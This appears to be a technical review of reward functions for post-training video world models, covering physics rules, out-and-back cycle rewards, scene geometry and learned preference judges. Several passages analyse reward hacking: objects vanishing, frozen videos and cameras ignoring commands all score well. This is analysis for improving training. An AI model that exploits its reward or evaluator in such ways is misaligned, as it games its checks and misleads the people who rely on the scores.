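A single starting image also leaves the landing time uncertain. A small object close to the camera can look the same as a large one further away. The small one might fall 0.5 metres and land after 0.32 seconds, while the large one falls 1.5 metres and takes 0.55 seconds. The researchers trained a model on drops with a wide range of such possibilities, then generated 128 videos from each of 50 images. The individual falls were consistent with real ones, but the distribution of landing times was wrong for all 50 images. PISA's rewards are unlikely to correct this, because each compares a video with only one simulated fall.

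### The constant-acceleration rule

A physical rule can judge a fall without knowing its exact course. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, built their NewtonRewards method on Newton's second law, by which an object's acceleration equals the force on it divided by its mass. If the force stays constant, so does the acceleration $a$, and the velocity $v$ changes by the same amount in every interval $\Delta t$ between frames:

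$$v_{t+1} - v_t = a\,\Delta t, \qquad v_t - v_{t-1} = a\,\Delta t .$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$v_{t+1} - 2v_t + v_{t-1} = 0 .$$

The acceleration has dropped out, so the rule works without knowing the strength of gravity in pixels, the distance to the camera or the slope of a ramp. Velocity is not directly available from a video, so Le and colleagues use optical flow $\phi_t$, the displacement in pixels from frame $t$ to the next. The penalty is

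$$R_{\text{kinematic}} = \lVert \phi_{t+1} - 2\phi_t + \phi_{t-1} \rVert^2 ,$$

and training adjusts the model to lower it.

The same rule covers free fall, horizontal throws, throws at an angle, and sliding down or up a ramp. In a horizontal throw, the horizontal flow stays constant while the vertical flow grows in equal steps, and both satisfy the equation. On a ramp of angle $\theta$ with friction coefficient $\mu$, an object sliding down accelerates at $g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta)$, which is 4.4 metres per second squared for a slope of 30 degrees and a coefficient of 0.06. The paper uses the same magnitude for sliding up, but friction then acts downhill along with gravity, so the object decelerates at 5.4 metres per second squared. The rule still holds in each direction because it only requires constant acceleration, but it fails briefly when an object stops and slides back.

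Many wrong videos satisfy the rule too. In the examples below, positive numbers mean downward movement.

| Vertical flow (pixels per frame) | What the video shows | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | a correct fall | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | an object hanging in the air, or no object | 0 |
| 3, 3, 3 | an object floating down at a steady speed | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | a fall with half the correct gravity | 0 |
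| 6, 8, 10, 12 | an object falling through the floor | 0 |
| 6, 8, −7, −5 | a correct bounce | 289 at each of two frames |

For the bounce, the first three flows give −7 − 16 + 6 = −17 and the last three give −5 + 14 + 8 = 17. Both squares are 289. The rule therefore penalises a ball that bounces correctly and accepts one that sinks through the floor.

The set-up discourages some of these faults. The model receives the first four frames of a simulated video, which already contain three flows, say 2, 4 and 6. If the penalty includes these frames, continuing with 8 and 10 adds no penalty, while continuing with 6 and 6 adds a penalty of 4 at the frame where the acceleration stops. After that, the object can float down at the same speed without further penalty.

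### The second reward and its reference video

Le and colleagues add a second reward, which they call mass conservation. A video doesn't show an object's mass, but its appearance gives clues to its material. They therefore use V-JEPA 2, a pre-trained video network, to turn both the generated video and the matching simulation into feature vectors $z_t$, and penalise the difference:

$$R_{\text{mass}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \lVert z_t^{\text{generated}} - z_t^{\text{simulated}} \rVert^2 .$$

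The mass reward compares visual features, which are an unreliable guide to mass. A hollow ball and a solid one that look alike would have the same features. A change of colour could also alter the features without affecting the mass. The reward is in effect another fidelity metric, similar to LPIPS but with features from a video network. The constant-acceleration rule needs no reference video, but the complete method needs one for every training example, as PISA does.

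### Results on NewtonBench-60K

To test the method, Le and colleagues created NewtonBench-60K, a set of 60,000 simulated videos of the five kinds of motion, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each video shows two seconds of motion from a fixed side view, in 32 frames of 512 by 512 pixels. The researchers fine-tuned Open-Sora on the training videos, then trained it further with either their own rewards or one of PISA's. The next table shows the improvement over fine-tuning alone, with negative numbers for results that got worse. Chamfer distance measures how far apart the outlines of the generated and simulated objects are.

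| Reward | Position | Chamfer distance | IoU | Velocity | Acceleration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISA, optical flow | 5.10% | 6.18% | 6.88% | −0.25% | 18.12% | 7.61% |
| PISA, segmentation | −0.09% | −0.57% | 3.17% | −0.14% | 0.91% | 0.65% |
| NewtonRewards, complete | 12.39% | 7.25% | 14.78% | 5.87% | 8.46% | 9.75% |
| Acceleration rule only | 3.92% | 5.26% | 5.62% | 1.97% | 23.75% | 8.10% |
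| Mass reward only | −1.00% | −1.27% | 3.81% | −0.04% | −0.23% | 0.25% |

NewtonRewards has the highest average gain, 9.75 per cent, compared with 7.61 per cent for PISA's best reward. The 7.61 figure seems to contain a small error, since the five entries in that row average 7.2 per cent. PISA's depth reward gave almost no average gain. NewtonRewards was also more consistent, improving the average for all five kinds of motion. PISA's flow reward helped with free fall and angled throws but did worse than fine-tuning alone for objects sliding down a ramp.

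Le and colleagues conclude that matching visual features does not enforce physical laws. The results for depth and segmentation fit this conclusion, but those for optical flow do not. PISA's flow reward lowered the acceleration error by 18.12 per cent, more than twice as much as the complete NewtonRewards method did. In this comparison, NewtonRewards is strong on position, shape and velocity, but not on acceleration, the quantity its rule is based on.

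The two rewards also work much better together than their separate results suggest. The mass reward produced almost no gain by itself, but adding it to the acceleration rule raised the gain in position from 3.92 to 12.39 per cent and the gain in IoU from 5.62 to 14.78 per cent. This may be because the rule makes the motion smooth and the reference features keep the object in the right place.

A second test used conditions outside the training range, such as higher starting points, steeper ramps and different friction. Compared with fine-tuning alone, NewtonRewards lowered the position error by 7.0 per cent, the velocity error by 9.8 per cent and the acceleration error by 16.1 per cent. These gains suggest that the model learned more than the particular trajectories in its training videos, but it was still much less accurate under the new conditions. Its acceleration error was 5.16 even after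 post-training, compared with 3.32 for the fine-tuned model without any reward under familiar conditions. The test did not include PISA's rewards, so it doesn't show whether rewarding a physical rule generalises better than rewarding agreement with simulated flow.

### Why the objects vanished

When Le and colleagues trained with the acceleration rule alone, objects disappeared from some of the videos. An empty scene has zero flow everywhere, so it satisfies the rule perfectly. The researchers call this reward hacking, and the empty scene is the same kind of degenerate solution as EVA's motionless robot.

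The formula may have further favored videos in which the object vanishes because of how it treats individual pixels. Le and colleagues compute the penalty over the entire frame, and the formula suggests that the program compares the flow at fixed positions. A small ball that falls at 10 pixels per frame may cover a given pixel in only one frame. If so, the flow at that pixel is 0, 10, 0 over three frames, which gives a penalty of 400 even though the ball moves correctly. A larger object causes the same problem at its edges. Under this reading, a correct fall always has some penalty, and only a scene without movement has none.

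The scores barely reflected the vanishing objects. The acceleration error fell by 23.75 per cent, the best result in the comparison, and the average gain of 8.10 per cent was higher than for any of PISA's rewards. Position and IoU also improved, so the objects probably vanished in only part of the videos.

The acceleration metric may also reward a model for making objects stop moving. It divides changes in position by the square of the time between frames, which at 16 frames per second means multiplying them by 256. If positions are fractions of the frame's width, an object that jumps by 1 per cent of that width for a single frame produces an acceleration error of about 5, larger than the fine-tuned model's average of 3.32. Removing such jitter improves the score a great deal, whether the object moves more smoothly or stops altogether. The researchers discovered the problem by looking at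 the videos.

With the mass reward, objects stayed visible, because an empty scene has very different features from a simulation that contains a cube.

### Moving cameras, collisions and liquids

NewtonRewards depends on a fixed camera and a static background, which allow the researchers to treat all optical flow as movement of the object. It also assumes the object stays at roughly the same distance from the camera. Suppose an object approaches at a constant speed, with its distance shrinking from 4 metres to 3, 2 and 1, and passes 1 metre to the side of the camera. Its image might be 30, 40, 60 and 120 pixels from the centre of the frame. The flows between frames are then 10, 20 and 60 pixels, which gives a penalty of 900 although the object isn't accelerating.

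The force must also remain constant, which excludes pendulums, springs and impacts. Even a simple fall soon breaks this condition, because an object dropped from 1.5 metres lands after 0.55 seconds, or about nine of the 32 frames. If it stays where it lands, with flows of 6, 8, 0 and 0, the penalties total 164, whereas falling through the floor incurs no penalty. The mass reward can counteract this by again relying on the reference video, in which the simulated object also lands.

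PISA's rewards need no special rule for impacts, since the simulator has already calculated them. But like other comparisons with a single reference, they penalise a physically possible bounce if the simulated object rolled the other way. Rädsch and colleagues point out the same weakness in Physics-IQ.

A reward based on conservation laws could accept several valid outcomes. Rädsch and colleagues describe Morpheus, a benchmark that checks whether the motion in a video conserves quantities such as total energy and angular momentum. In the earlier example, the ball hits the floor at a speed of 8 and leaves it at 7, so it keeps about 77 per cent of its kinetic energy, which is possible. If it left at a speed of 10, it would have gained energy without any source. The check needs a clear trajectory for each object, so it does not naturally extend to splashes or flowing liquids.

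A learned network can score such scenes without an explicit rule. The *physics IQ benchmark* page lists a version of Magi-1 that generates several videos and uses V-JEPA 2 to choose the best one. This raised its score from 56.0 to 62.6 with three seconds of video as input, and from 30.2 to 36.9 with a single image. The benchmark includes collisions and liquids, but the overall score doesn't show which kinds of experiment improved. Physics-IQ was also the subject of a public challenge in 2025, and some methods optimise for it directly. Rädsch and colleagues warn that errors in the benchmark can then influence how developers build their models.

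## Rewarding a return to the starting view: temporal consistency in WorldCycle

A rule about acceleration covers a second or two of motion, but someone exploring a generated house also needs the kitchen to look the same after a walk down the hall. No recording of their walk exists for comparison. *WorldCycle* avoids the need for one by sending the camera out and back along the same route, so the last view should match the first.

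### Three meanings of temporal consistency

The term covers at least three properties of a video:

- smooth change, so that brightness, texture and position don't jump from one frame to the next;
- stable identity, so that a cup keeps its shape and colour as it moves;
- a stable scene, so that a place looks the same when the camera comes back to it.

A cup that fades from red to blue over ten seconds changes smoothly but doesn't keep its identity. If a kitchen gains a window while the camera is in the hall, nothing jumps and no visible object changes, but the scene isn't stable. Short clips tend to hide both faults. Li and colleagues point out that small errors in single frames can build up over time into artefacts that a short clip doesn't reveal.

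### Why a penalty on change favours a frozen video

The simplest reward for smoothness penalises differences between neighbouring frames:

$$R_{\text{smooth}} = -\sum_t \lVert x_{t+1} - x_t \rVert^2 .$$

Its highest value is 0, which a video reaches only if all its frames are identical. Suppose the glint, the one white pixel in the black row, moves one place per frame. Each step darkens one pixel and lights another, which adds 2 to the penalty, so ten steps add 20. If the glint instead stays put and fades evenly to black over ten steps, each step adds 0.01, for a total of 0.1. The penalty is therefore smaller when the object disappears than when it moves.

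Measuring changes in motion solves part of the problem. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on world models for first-person shooter games, scores smoothness by how much the optical flow changes from one pair of frames to the next. This doesn't penalize a steady pan, but it doesn't penalize a frozen video either. *VGGRPO* (2026) rewards smooth camera paths by scoring a jitter error $e$ as $1/(1+e)$. A camera that never moves has no jitter, so it would get the full score of 1.

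### FVD's bias towards single frames

FVD compares generated videos with real ones, which move, so it ought to penalise a frozen set heavily. Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*. They made two sets of warped or blurred real videos. In one set, every frame of a clip had the same distortion. In the other, each frame had a new distortion of the same severity, which made the picture wobble. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a metric for single images, differed by at most 1.1 per cent between the two sets. The wobble raised FVD by 14 to 36 per cent on five collections of videos, but by only 3.6 per cent on a collection of faces.

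Next, the researchers took 16,384 videos from each of several generators and froze them by repeating the first frame 16 times. From these they picked about 2,000 that together gave a low FVD. For two of the four generators trained on time-lapse videos of the sky, the selected frozen videos matched or beat the ordinary moving ones. DIGAN's frozen videos scored 116, compared with 157 for its moving videos. The comparison somewhat favours the frozen videos, because the selection also picked the best-looking frames while the moving videos were a random sample. On videos of people exercising or doing tai chi, even the selected frozen videos scored clearly worse than moving ones.

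Ge and colleagues trace the bias to I3D, FVD's action-recognition network, which can recognise "playing saxophone" by detecting a saxophone, without analysing movement. Features from VideoMAE-v2, a network that learned by filling in hidden parts of unlabelled videos, reduced the bias considerably. With these features, DIGAN's frozen selection scored 363, while its moving videos scored 175.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, explain the difference by splitting the distance among separate directions in the feature space. They rebuilt the blurred videos and identified ten directions tied mainly to the blur and ten tied to the flicker. With I3D, 66 per cent of the flickering set's distance from real video lay along the blur directions and 27 per cent along the flicker directions. With VideoMAE-v2, the shares were 18 and 61 per cent. For videos from a real generator,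 ModelScope, the shares were 29 and 15 per cent with I3D and about 10 per cent each with VideoMAE-v2. Most of ModelScope's distance under VideoMAE-v2 therefore comes from something other than blur or flicker.

The alternatives have not replaced the original FVD. *SCOPE* still uses FVD with I3D features, alongside a similarity score based on V-JEPA, the video network behind JEDi. None of this tests whether a scene stays stable, though, because Ge and colleagues mostly used 16-frame clips and Luo and colleagues 32-frame clips, and a camera rarely has time to leave a room and return in clips that short.

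### Out and back

Most sequences of commands have no known correct ending, but if a sequence ends by undoing each command in reverse order, the final frame should be the first one, whatever the scene contains. With $T_a$ as the change that command $a$ makes to the camera's position and direction, and $a^{-1}$ as the opposite command,

$$T_{a^{-1}} \circ T_a = I,$$

where $I$ means no change. The researchers behind *WorldCycle* used this rule to post-train WorldPlay, the same camera-controlled model that WorldCompass had started from.

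To compare two frames, a program called CoTracker follows $N$ points from one to the other. In frames of height $H$ and width $W$, the distance is the average shift of these points, divided by the image size:

$$d(o_i,o_j) = \frac{1}{N(H+W)} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert p_n^i - p_n^j \rVert_2 .$$

For $m$ commands followed by their inverses, the spatial reward compares every frame on the way out with its mirror image on the way back:

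$$R_{\text{spatial}} = \frac{1}{m+1} \sum_{i=0}^{m} \exp\!\big[-\alpha\, d(o_i, o_{2m-i})\big].$$

The temporal reward is for repetition. The model runs the same cycle of $L$ steps $K$ times, and the program compares each frame of a later pass, $o_k^i$, with the frame at the same point in the first pass:

$$R_{\text{temporal}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{2\le k\le K,\ 0\le i\le L}\ e^{-\alpha\, d(o_k^i,\, o_1^i)} .$$

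For example, the commands forward, turn right, turn left and backward produce frames 0 to 4, where frame 0 is the starting view. Frame 3, after the turn back, should match frame 1, after the step forward, and frame 4 should match frame 0. Suppose the frames measure 400 by 600 pixels and $\alpha$ is 10. If the points in frame 3 are on average 10 pixels from their places in frame 1, the distance is 0.01 and the pair scores $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.905. If the points in frame 4 are on average 30 pixels from their places in frame 0, that pair scores 0.741. The formula also compares frame 2 with itself, which always scores 1. The spatial reward is the average of the three scores, 0.882.

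The model then runs the cycle again, starting from the frame that was already 30 pixels off. The five frames of this second pass differ from those of the first by 30, 30, 40, 40 and 50 pixels. The scores are 0.741, 0.741, 0.670, 0.670 and 0.607, so the temporal reward is 0.686. Comparing each pass with the first, rather than the previous one, reveals slow drift.

### The camera that ignores its commands

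A model that ignores every command and repeats the starting frame has a distance of 0 for every pair, so both rewards reach their maximum of 1. A model also gets the full cycle reward if it turns by 10 degrees when it should turn by 30, then turns back by 10, or if it swaps left and right.

The complete reward therefore adds the action-following score from WorldCompass and HPSv3's score for visual quality:

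$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{spatial}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{temporal}} + 2.0\,R_{\text{action}} + 1.0\,R_{\text{quality}} .$$

When the command is to go straight ahead, a frozen video gets the rotation right but the movement wrong, so it earns half of WorldCompass's action score and loses 1.0 after weighting. The moving video in the example loses 0.118 of the spatial reward and, after weighting, 0.157 of the temporal reward. At equal visual quality, the moving video therefore gets a much higher total reward. The frozen video would score higher if drift took away more than 1.0 of the moving video's 1.5 available points for the cycle.

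Even with the added terms, a model can get a full action score by moving the camera too little in both directions, because that score ignores how far the camera moves. The scales of the scores may also matter. HPSv3 scores lie between about 9 and 12 in the paper's tests, so if the program adds them without rescaling, one point of visual quality counts as much as the entire spatial reward.

For each starting image, the model generates 16 videos, and training uses contrastive denoising to favour the better ones. The temporal reward is added only after 300 steps, because comparing passes means little until single cycles return to the starting view. Training also varies the number of cycles in a rollout so that the model can't simply learn to reverse halfway through.

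The paper presents the mirrored pairs as a way to locate where drift begins. The pairs contain that information, but the formula averages them into one number for the whole video, and training updates the model only on the last clip. So an early mistake lowers the reward without directly changing how the model generates early clips.

### Results on CycleBench

The researchers also built CycleBench, a benchmark with 380 starting images and 47 command sequences. Some sequences go out and back, some follow a closed path such as a rectangle, some repeat a cycle, and some join two different cycles. Endpoint drift is the distance between the first and last frames, and mirrored-path drift is the average distance between matching frames on the way out and back.

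| Test | Endpoint drift, WorldPlay → WorldCycle | Correct actions, WorldPlay → WorldCycle |
|---|---|---|
| 125 frames, simple actions | 0.076 → 0.026 | 0.635 → 0.833 |
| 253 frames, simple actions | 0.092 → 0.038 | 0.695 → 0.878 |
| 381 frames, simple actions | 0.302 → 0.163 | 0.073 → 0.095 |
| 125 frames, combined actions | 0.119 → 0.057 | 0.136 → 0.553 |

WorldCompass is the fairer comparison, because it already had the action and quality rewards. At 125 frames, the cycle rewards reduced endpoint drift from WorldCompass's 0.038 to 0.026, and mirrored-path drift from 0.034 to 0.019. WorldCompass had already halved the base model's endpoint drift without a reward for returning, presumably because a camera that correctly follows both "forward" and "backward" ends up near its starting point.

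For combined actions, most of the gain in accuracy also seems to come from the older WorldCompass recipe. WorldCycle scores 0.553, about four times the base model's 0.136 but only 11 per cent above WorldCompass's implied score of about 0.50. Combined actions were rare in pre-training but included in post-training, so although the paper calls them unseen, the test is weak evidence of how the model handles movements it wasn't trained on.

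Both cycle rewards helped reduce endpoint drift. Without the temporal reward, drift was 0.033 at 125 frames and 0.212 at 381. Without the spatial reward, it was 0.059 and 0.268.

At 381 frames, WorldCycle followed fewer than one command in ten. The longest training rollouts had 16 clips of 16 frames, or 256 frames, so the test went well beyond the training length. That doesn't explain why WorldPlay, which had no such post-training, collapsed at the same length. Wang and colleagues had reported 54.8 per cent correct actions for WorldCompass at about 381 frames, with the harder combined commands, so a difference in the test or the scoring may be partly responsible. Low drift is weak evidence of a stable scene when the camera hasn't followed the commands.

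The size of the drift is also unclear. The paper says CycleBench reports drift in pixels, but an average of 0.026 pixels would be an implausibly exact return. When too few points match, the benchmark uses the whole image diagonal as the distance. In a frame of 400 by 600 pixels, one such failure among 380 videos would raise the average by almost 2 pixels. The values seem to be normalized, probably by image size as in training. If so, the drift in such a frame is about 26 pixels for WorldCycle and 38 for WorldCompass.

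CycleBench matches points with RoMa, not CoTracker. A model trained on CoTracker's output could learn to produce textures that CoTracker matches wrongly, and a test with CoTracker would then show progress where there was none. The training formula also leaves out unreliable matches, so a badly damaged frame might score well on the few points that remain. RoMa makes different errors, and the image-diagonal rule penalises damaged frames. Both programs still depend on visible texture and may share weaknesses on a plain wall or an empty sky. The scores for action following and visual quality lack this safeguard because they come from the same evaluators that supplied the rewards.

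Scores from VBench, a separate set of video metrics, confirm that a smooth video can still have an unstable scene. At 125 frames, WorldPlay has the best score for lack of flicker, with 0.956 against 0.946 for WorldCompass and 0.945 for WorldCycle, yet it drifts the most. It also follows the fewest commands, so it may flicker less because it moves less. VBench's score for keeping the subject's identity reverses the ranking, with 0.950 for WorldPlay, 0.963 for WorldCompass and 0.968 for WorldCycle. High visual quality doesn't indicate a stable scene either. Lingbot World v2, a larger model with 14 billion parameters, has the highest quality score in the comparison, 12.11, but an endpoint drift of 0.198.

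### Moving objects and irreversible events

The inverse rule applies only to the camera. If a dog crosses the room while the camera goes out and back, the last frame should show the dog somewhere else, but WorldCycle's reward is higher if the dog stays where it was or walks backwards to its starting place. Training only on out-and-back routes may also teach the model to replay its earlier frames in reverse. The rectangular routes in CycleBench could show whether this happens, but the paper's main results average them with the other routes.

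Irreversible events are a bigger problem for the cycle reward. Suppose a robot arm pushes a glass off a table and then retraces its path. The glass should remain broken on the floor, but the reward is highest if it reassembles on the table. The same goes for spilled water. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't suit deformation, contact between objects or lasting changes, and they suggest conservation laws or equivalent end states as possible substitutes. Even a camera may not return to its starting point. If a wall stops it on the way forward, the matching backward command takes it past where it began.

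### Rewards from the geometry of a scene

Geometry offers a check that needs neither commands nor a return journey. When a camera moves through a static scene, a point in one frame can appear only along a particular line in the next, called its epipolar line. Kupyn, Uscidda and colleagues (2025), in *Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models*, turned this constraint into a training signal. A program matches points $x$ and $x'$ between two frames and estimates the matrix $F$ that best relates them. For an exact match $x'^{\top} F x = 0$, and the Sampson error measures the deviation:

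$$S = \frac{(x'^{\top} F x)^2}{\lVert \nabla_x (x'^{\top} F x)\rVert^2 + \lVert \nabla_{x'} (x'^{\top} F x)\rVert^2}.$$

If the camera slides sideways without turning, each epipolar line is a row of pixels. A point that moves 20 pixels along its row has no error, because the size of that shift depends on the point's distance from the camera. A point that also drops by 3 pixels has an error of $3^2/2 = 4.5$. The method therefore detects a shelf that sags as the camera passes but may miss one that stretches along the direction of travel.

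For each prompt, Kupyn and colleagues generated several videos and paired those with low average error against those with high error. They then applied direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs without needing a numerical reward. Epipolar error fell by 31 per cent, and human-rated consistency rose from 54 to 72 per cent. WorldCycle lacks comparable evidence from human raters, since its main measures are all automatic. But the epipolar score compares only consecutive sampled frames, so it would not penalize a video in which a kitchen gains a window while the camera is in the hall. A WorldCycle route that leaves the kitchen and returns could reveal the change.

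The frozen video is a degenerate solution here too. Kupyn and colleagues note that a single repeated image is perfectly consistent, so they add a term that rewards variation over time, with a small weight of 0.001. A large weight could bring back the flicker that smoothness rewards try to remove, because flicker also counts as variation.

Moving objects also cause difficulty, because a walking person doesn't obey the geometry of a static scene. Kupyn and colleagues built their training pairs from static scenes only. *GeoFlow* (2026) instead checks the background against camera geometry and compares the appearance of moving objects along their paths. He, Ding and colleagues (2026) object in *WorldAlign* that methods which find moving objects by their motion also exempt a wall that wrongly slides or warps, which they should penalise.

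WorldAlign tracks the subject through the video, starting from its outline in the first image. It then masks out the subject, uses a neural network to reconstruct the rest of the scene as a single cloud of 3D points, and projects this cloud back into every frame. The reward is higher when the projections match the frames. Because the cloud combines all frames, it can in principle also reveal a change in a place that the camera revisits.

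Holding the camera still makes a close match easy, so He and colleagues subtract a penalty when the average camera movement $m$ falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$R_{\text{cam}} = -\max(0,\ \tau - m).$$

Unlike the variation term, this penalty depends on the estimated camera path, so flicker doesn't directly reduce it. Each reward is also normalized separately before the rewards are added, which keeps a score with a wide range from dominating the others. None of this geometry applies to the masked subject. WorldAlign uses a vision-language model to judge whether a dog moves naturally and keeps its markings, by having it answer a list of yes-or-no questions about the video.

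## Rewarding what people and vision-language models prefer

Many faults in generated videos are obvious to a viewer but hard to express as a rule. *PhysCorr* (Wang, Wang and Li, 2025) shows a knife that cuts meat without leaving a mark. *ReWorld* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes videos in which a lamp lights up as soon as the robot's hand approaches the plug, before anything has pressed the switch. Neither fault violates constant acceleration or camera geometry, and nobody could write a separate rule for every object in a kitchen. A learned judge can penalise such faults without such rules, but post-training may exploit the judge's errors.

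### How choices between videos become scores

Most of these judges are trained on comparisons, in which someone watches two videos and picks the better one. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had annotators both compare pairs of videos and rate each video from 1 to 5. Judges trained on the comparisons were consistently more accurate than those trained on the ratings, because people can often say which of two videos is better even when they rate both the same.

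The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each video a score $r$ and assumes that the probability of preferring video A to video B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} .$$

Suppose A shows the drawer sliding open, B shows it bending as it opens, and the judge scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The difference of 0.8 implies a 69 per cent chance that the annotator picks A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual choice, so it is 0.37 if the annotator picks A and 1.17 if they pick B. Even after a vote for A, training widens the gap between the scores, with a gradient proportional to the remaining 31 per cent. Adding 5 to every score would not change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to others from the same judge.

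The formula leaves no room for ties, and a judge trained without them often gave clearly different scores to videos that annotators considered equal. Liu and colleagues therefore used an extension with a parameter $\theta > 1$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}} , \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A \succ B) - P(B \succ A).$$

With $\theta = 5$, the value they use, the same scores give a 31 per cent chance that A is preferred, an 8 per cent chance that B is preferred and a 61 per cent chance of a tie. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) allows ties in its human evaluations for a similar reason, since forced choices between nearly equal videos add noise.

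### VideoAlign and HPSv3

Liu and colleagues trained their judge, VideoAlign, on about 182,000 comparisons between video clips. Twelve text-to-video models generated 108,000 clips from 16,000 prompts, and professional annotators compared pairs separately for visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the text. The judge is a small vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together. It computes the visual and motion scores before the text prompt appears in its input, so the prompt does not affect them.

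On new pairs with a clear winner, VideoAlign's scores matched people's preferences in 75.7 per cent of cases for visual quality, 74.7 for motion and 72.2 for text. When ties were included, the match on motion was 66.0 per cent, only 7 points better than random scores. Random scores do well in this test, probably because its scoring rule can count most pairs as ties. None of the three scores takes a player's or robot's commands into account, which limited VideoAlign's value in Minecraft.

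*HPSv3* (2025) describes a model that scores still images and was also trained on paired comparisons. It outputs an uncertainty with each score so that inconsistent votes on hard cases have less influence. To rate a video, researchers average its scores over several frames. Shuffling those frames would not change the average, so HPSv3 cannot detect a cup that jumps around the table or changes colour back and forth. On robot video, it was also a worse reward than closeness to the recording.

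### Four scores for robot videos in ReWorld

ReWorld applies to videos that a model generates from a starting image and an instruction, such as "push the block slowly across the table". Peng and colleagues score them on four dimensions:

- physical realism, meaning that objects persist, collide and fall as they should;
- embodiment plausibility, meaning that the robot's joints move smoothly and at possible speeds;
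- task completion, meaning that the robot handles the right object, in the right order, and reaches the goal;
- visual quality, meaning that the picture is sharp, stable and free of artefacts.

The labels came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, rather than from people. It rated about 20,000 videos from RH20T, a collection of robot recordings, from 1 to 6 on each dimension. A program then picked out pairs of videos that showed the same task, differed by at least two points on one dimension, and had identical ratings on the other three. A pair that differs only on physics can train the physics score without also training it to favour sharp pictures. About 195,000 of the 235,000 pairs in the training set differ on a single dimension in this way.

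The resulting judge, HERO, attaches four small networks to an existing video network. The physics score uses features from an early layer, which retain fine detail about edges and movement, while the task score uses a deep layer that represents more abstract content. Each learns from its own pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. A further loss on the weighted total keeps the four scores on comparable scales:

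$$R = 0.4\,R_{\text{task}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{embodiment}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{physics}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{visual}} .$$

Peng and colleagues used this reward to post-train Cosmos-2B, a flow-matching model they had first fine-tuned on robot recordings. Their method needs the ratio of a video's new probability to its old one. This ratio is hard to compute for a flow-matching model, so they estimate it from the change in denoising loss, as $e^{L_{\text{old}}-L_{\text{new}}}$. If the loss on a video falls from 0.50 to 0.40, the estimated ratio is 1.11.

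| Dimension | Weight | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion (1–10) | 0.4 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Embodiment plausibility (1–10) | 0.3 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Physical realism (1–10) | 0.2 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Visual quality (1–10) | 0.1 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Combined score (0–100) | | 54.4 | 61.9 |

More than half of the combined gain, 4.2 of 7.5 points, comes from the robot's own motion. Physics and task completion contribute 1.6 points each. FVD also improved, from 240 to 190, but PSNR fell from 16.1 to 15.2 decibels, which means the videos' pixels matched the recordings less closely even though their ratings rose.

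GPT-4o also produced the ratings in this table, using different instructions and a finer scale, so the gain could partly reflect its particular preferences. Peng and colleagues describe a blind comparison by five experts but report no win rates. They did check HERO against expert labels for 300 recordings, and it matched them 85.3 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was lowest on physics, at 79.1 per cent.

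The physics labels have a more basic problem, because RH20T shows real robots, which cannot break the laws of physics. In each of the 55,000 physics pairs, the two ratings differ by at least two points, so one of the recordings received a 4 or less. GPT-4o's instructions define a 4 as largely realistic but with noticeable violations, such as one object slightly penetrating another. The low ratings must therefore reflect misreadings or something other than physics, perhaps an awkward grasp or a confusing camera angle. HERO's training data for physical realism had no examples of a block sliding before the gripper touches it, one of the faults that post-training was supposed to remove. The expert test also used RH20T recordings, so it doesn't show how well HERO detects impossible events.

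### Judging a few actions at a time in WorldReward

*WorldReward* trains its judge on generated videos, which contain real faults. Wang and colleagues designed it for camera-controlled world models, where a command such as "turn left" affects only a few frames. A judge given a whole long video can miss those frames, so WorldReward splits the two videos being compared into chunks of four consecutive actions and compares them chunk by chunk.

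For each chunk, the judge receives six images with a caption and the commands. One is the starting image, which helps it detect whether the scene has drifted. Another is a grid of frames from the start, middle and end of every action in both videos. The other four each show the first and last frames of one action, side by side for the two videos. The contents of the frame should grow after a command to move forward and shift down after a command to tilt up. The judge writes out its reasoning, then names a winner or a tie separately for action following and visual quality.

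The video that wins more chunks then wins the comparison. If the verdicts on six chunks are A, A, B, tie, tie, tie, A wins by two to one. This method prevents one striking moment from deciding the result, but ignores how serious a fault is. If A is slightly better in two chunks but turns the wrong way in the third, it still wins, even though every later view is from the wrong direction.

To create training data, Wang and colleagues generated 50,000 pairs of videos with eight model variants and selected about 100,000 chunks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the first verdicts. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then re-examined the images and revised 42.1 per cent of the annotations, mostly by changing only the written reasoning. It changed at least one verdict in about 14 per cent of all annotations. Human reviewers accepted 87.0 per cent of a sample of its revisions. The judge is a fine-tuned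 version of Qwen3.5-9B, an open vision-language model.

Wang and colleagues tested the judge on the same 760 pairs used to test the path-reconstruction networks. None of these pairs were in the judge's training data. Three people had compared each pair for action following, appearance and motion. Each figure below is the share of pairs on which a judge's answer, which could be a tie, matched that of the human majority.

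| Judge | Action following | Appearance | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldReward | 77.6% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.2% | 79.9% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.8% | 80.1% | 60.8% |
| HPSv3 | – | 73.7% | – |
| VideoAlign | – | 61.3% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, not fine-tuned | 48.4% | 48.3% | 43.8% |

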